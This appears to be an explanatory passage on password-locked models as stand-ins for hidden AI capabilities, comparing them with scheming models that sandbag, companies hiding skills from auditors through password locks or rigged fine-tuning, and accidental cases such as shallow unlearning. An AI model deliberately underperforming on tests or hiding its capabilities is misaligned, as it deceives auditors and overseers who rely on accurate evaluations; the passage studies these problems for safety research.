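A model's skill can stay hidden because the model schemes, because its developer conceals the skill, or because nobody has found the right way to ask for it. Password-locked models represent some of these situations better than others.

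A locked model copies how a scheming model would behave on a test, but not its reasons for doing so. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* places its own models somewhere between ordinary models that nobody has prompted well and coherent schemers. Copying the behavior may be good enough for studying training on the test itself, because demonstrations act directly on the answers. Locked models are a much worse match for scheming models when studying transfer to other tests, since what a scheming model learns from a demonstration could depend on why it was failing.

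In *Password-locked models*, Roger warned that companies facing regulation might password-lock their models to deceive auditors, or achieve something similar with secret developer prompts. Letting auditors send prompts through the same interface as the company's staff would not expose the lock, because only the staff would know the password.

The ease of unlocking models in the laboratory offers little reassurance when a company is trying to hide a model's skill. Roger and Greenblatt think such a company could probably rig the fine-tuning as well, for example if auditors have to use its own training service. Greenblatt and colleagues also mention self-destructing models, which are designed to resist fine-tuning for harmful purposes. Auditors who could train the parameters on their own computers would avoid a rigged training service, but they could still face a model designed to resist fine-tuning.

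Accidental failures are common, and training has often fixed them. Roger gives GPT-3 as an example. Users prompted it with solved examples and told it that it was an expert, with mixed success. Training it to follow instructions worked much better. A model that fails by accident may generalise very widely from good answers in a few domains, so a password-locked model could make the problem look harder than it is. It could also make the problem look easier, because good answers may be much less salient in a model that has never been trained to give them.

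Some kinds of accidental sandbagging are more like password-locking. Developers sometimes use unlearning to try to erase dangerous knowledge from a model, but shallow versions can leave the knowledge in place while preventing ordinary prompts from eliciting it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* lists this as one way to create sandbagging by mistake. Another is to train a model not to refuse openly, which could lead it to give worse answers without warning instead. Unlike with a password-locked model, developers in these cases have no password they could use to confirm that the knowledge was there all along.
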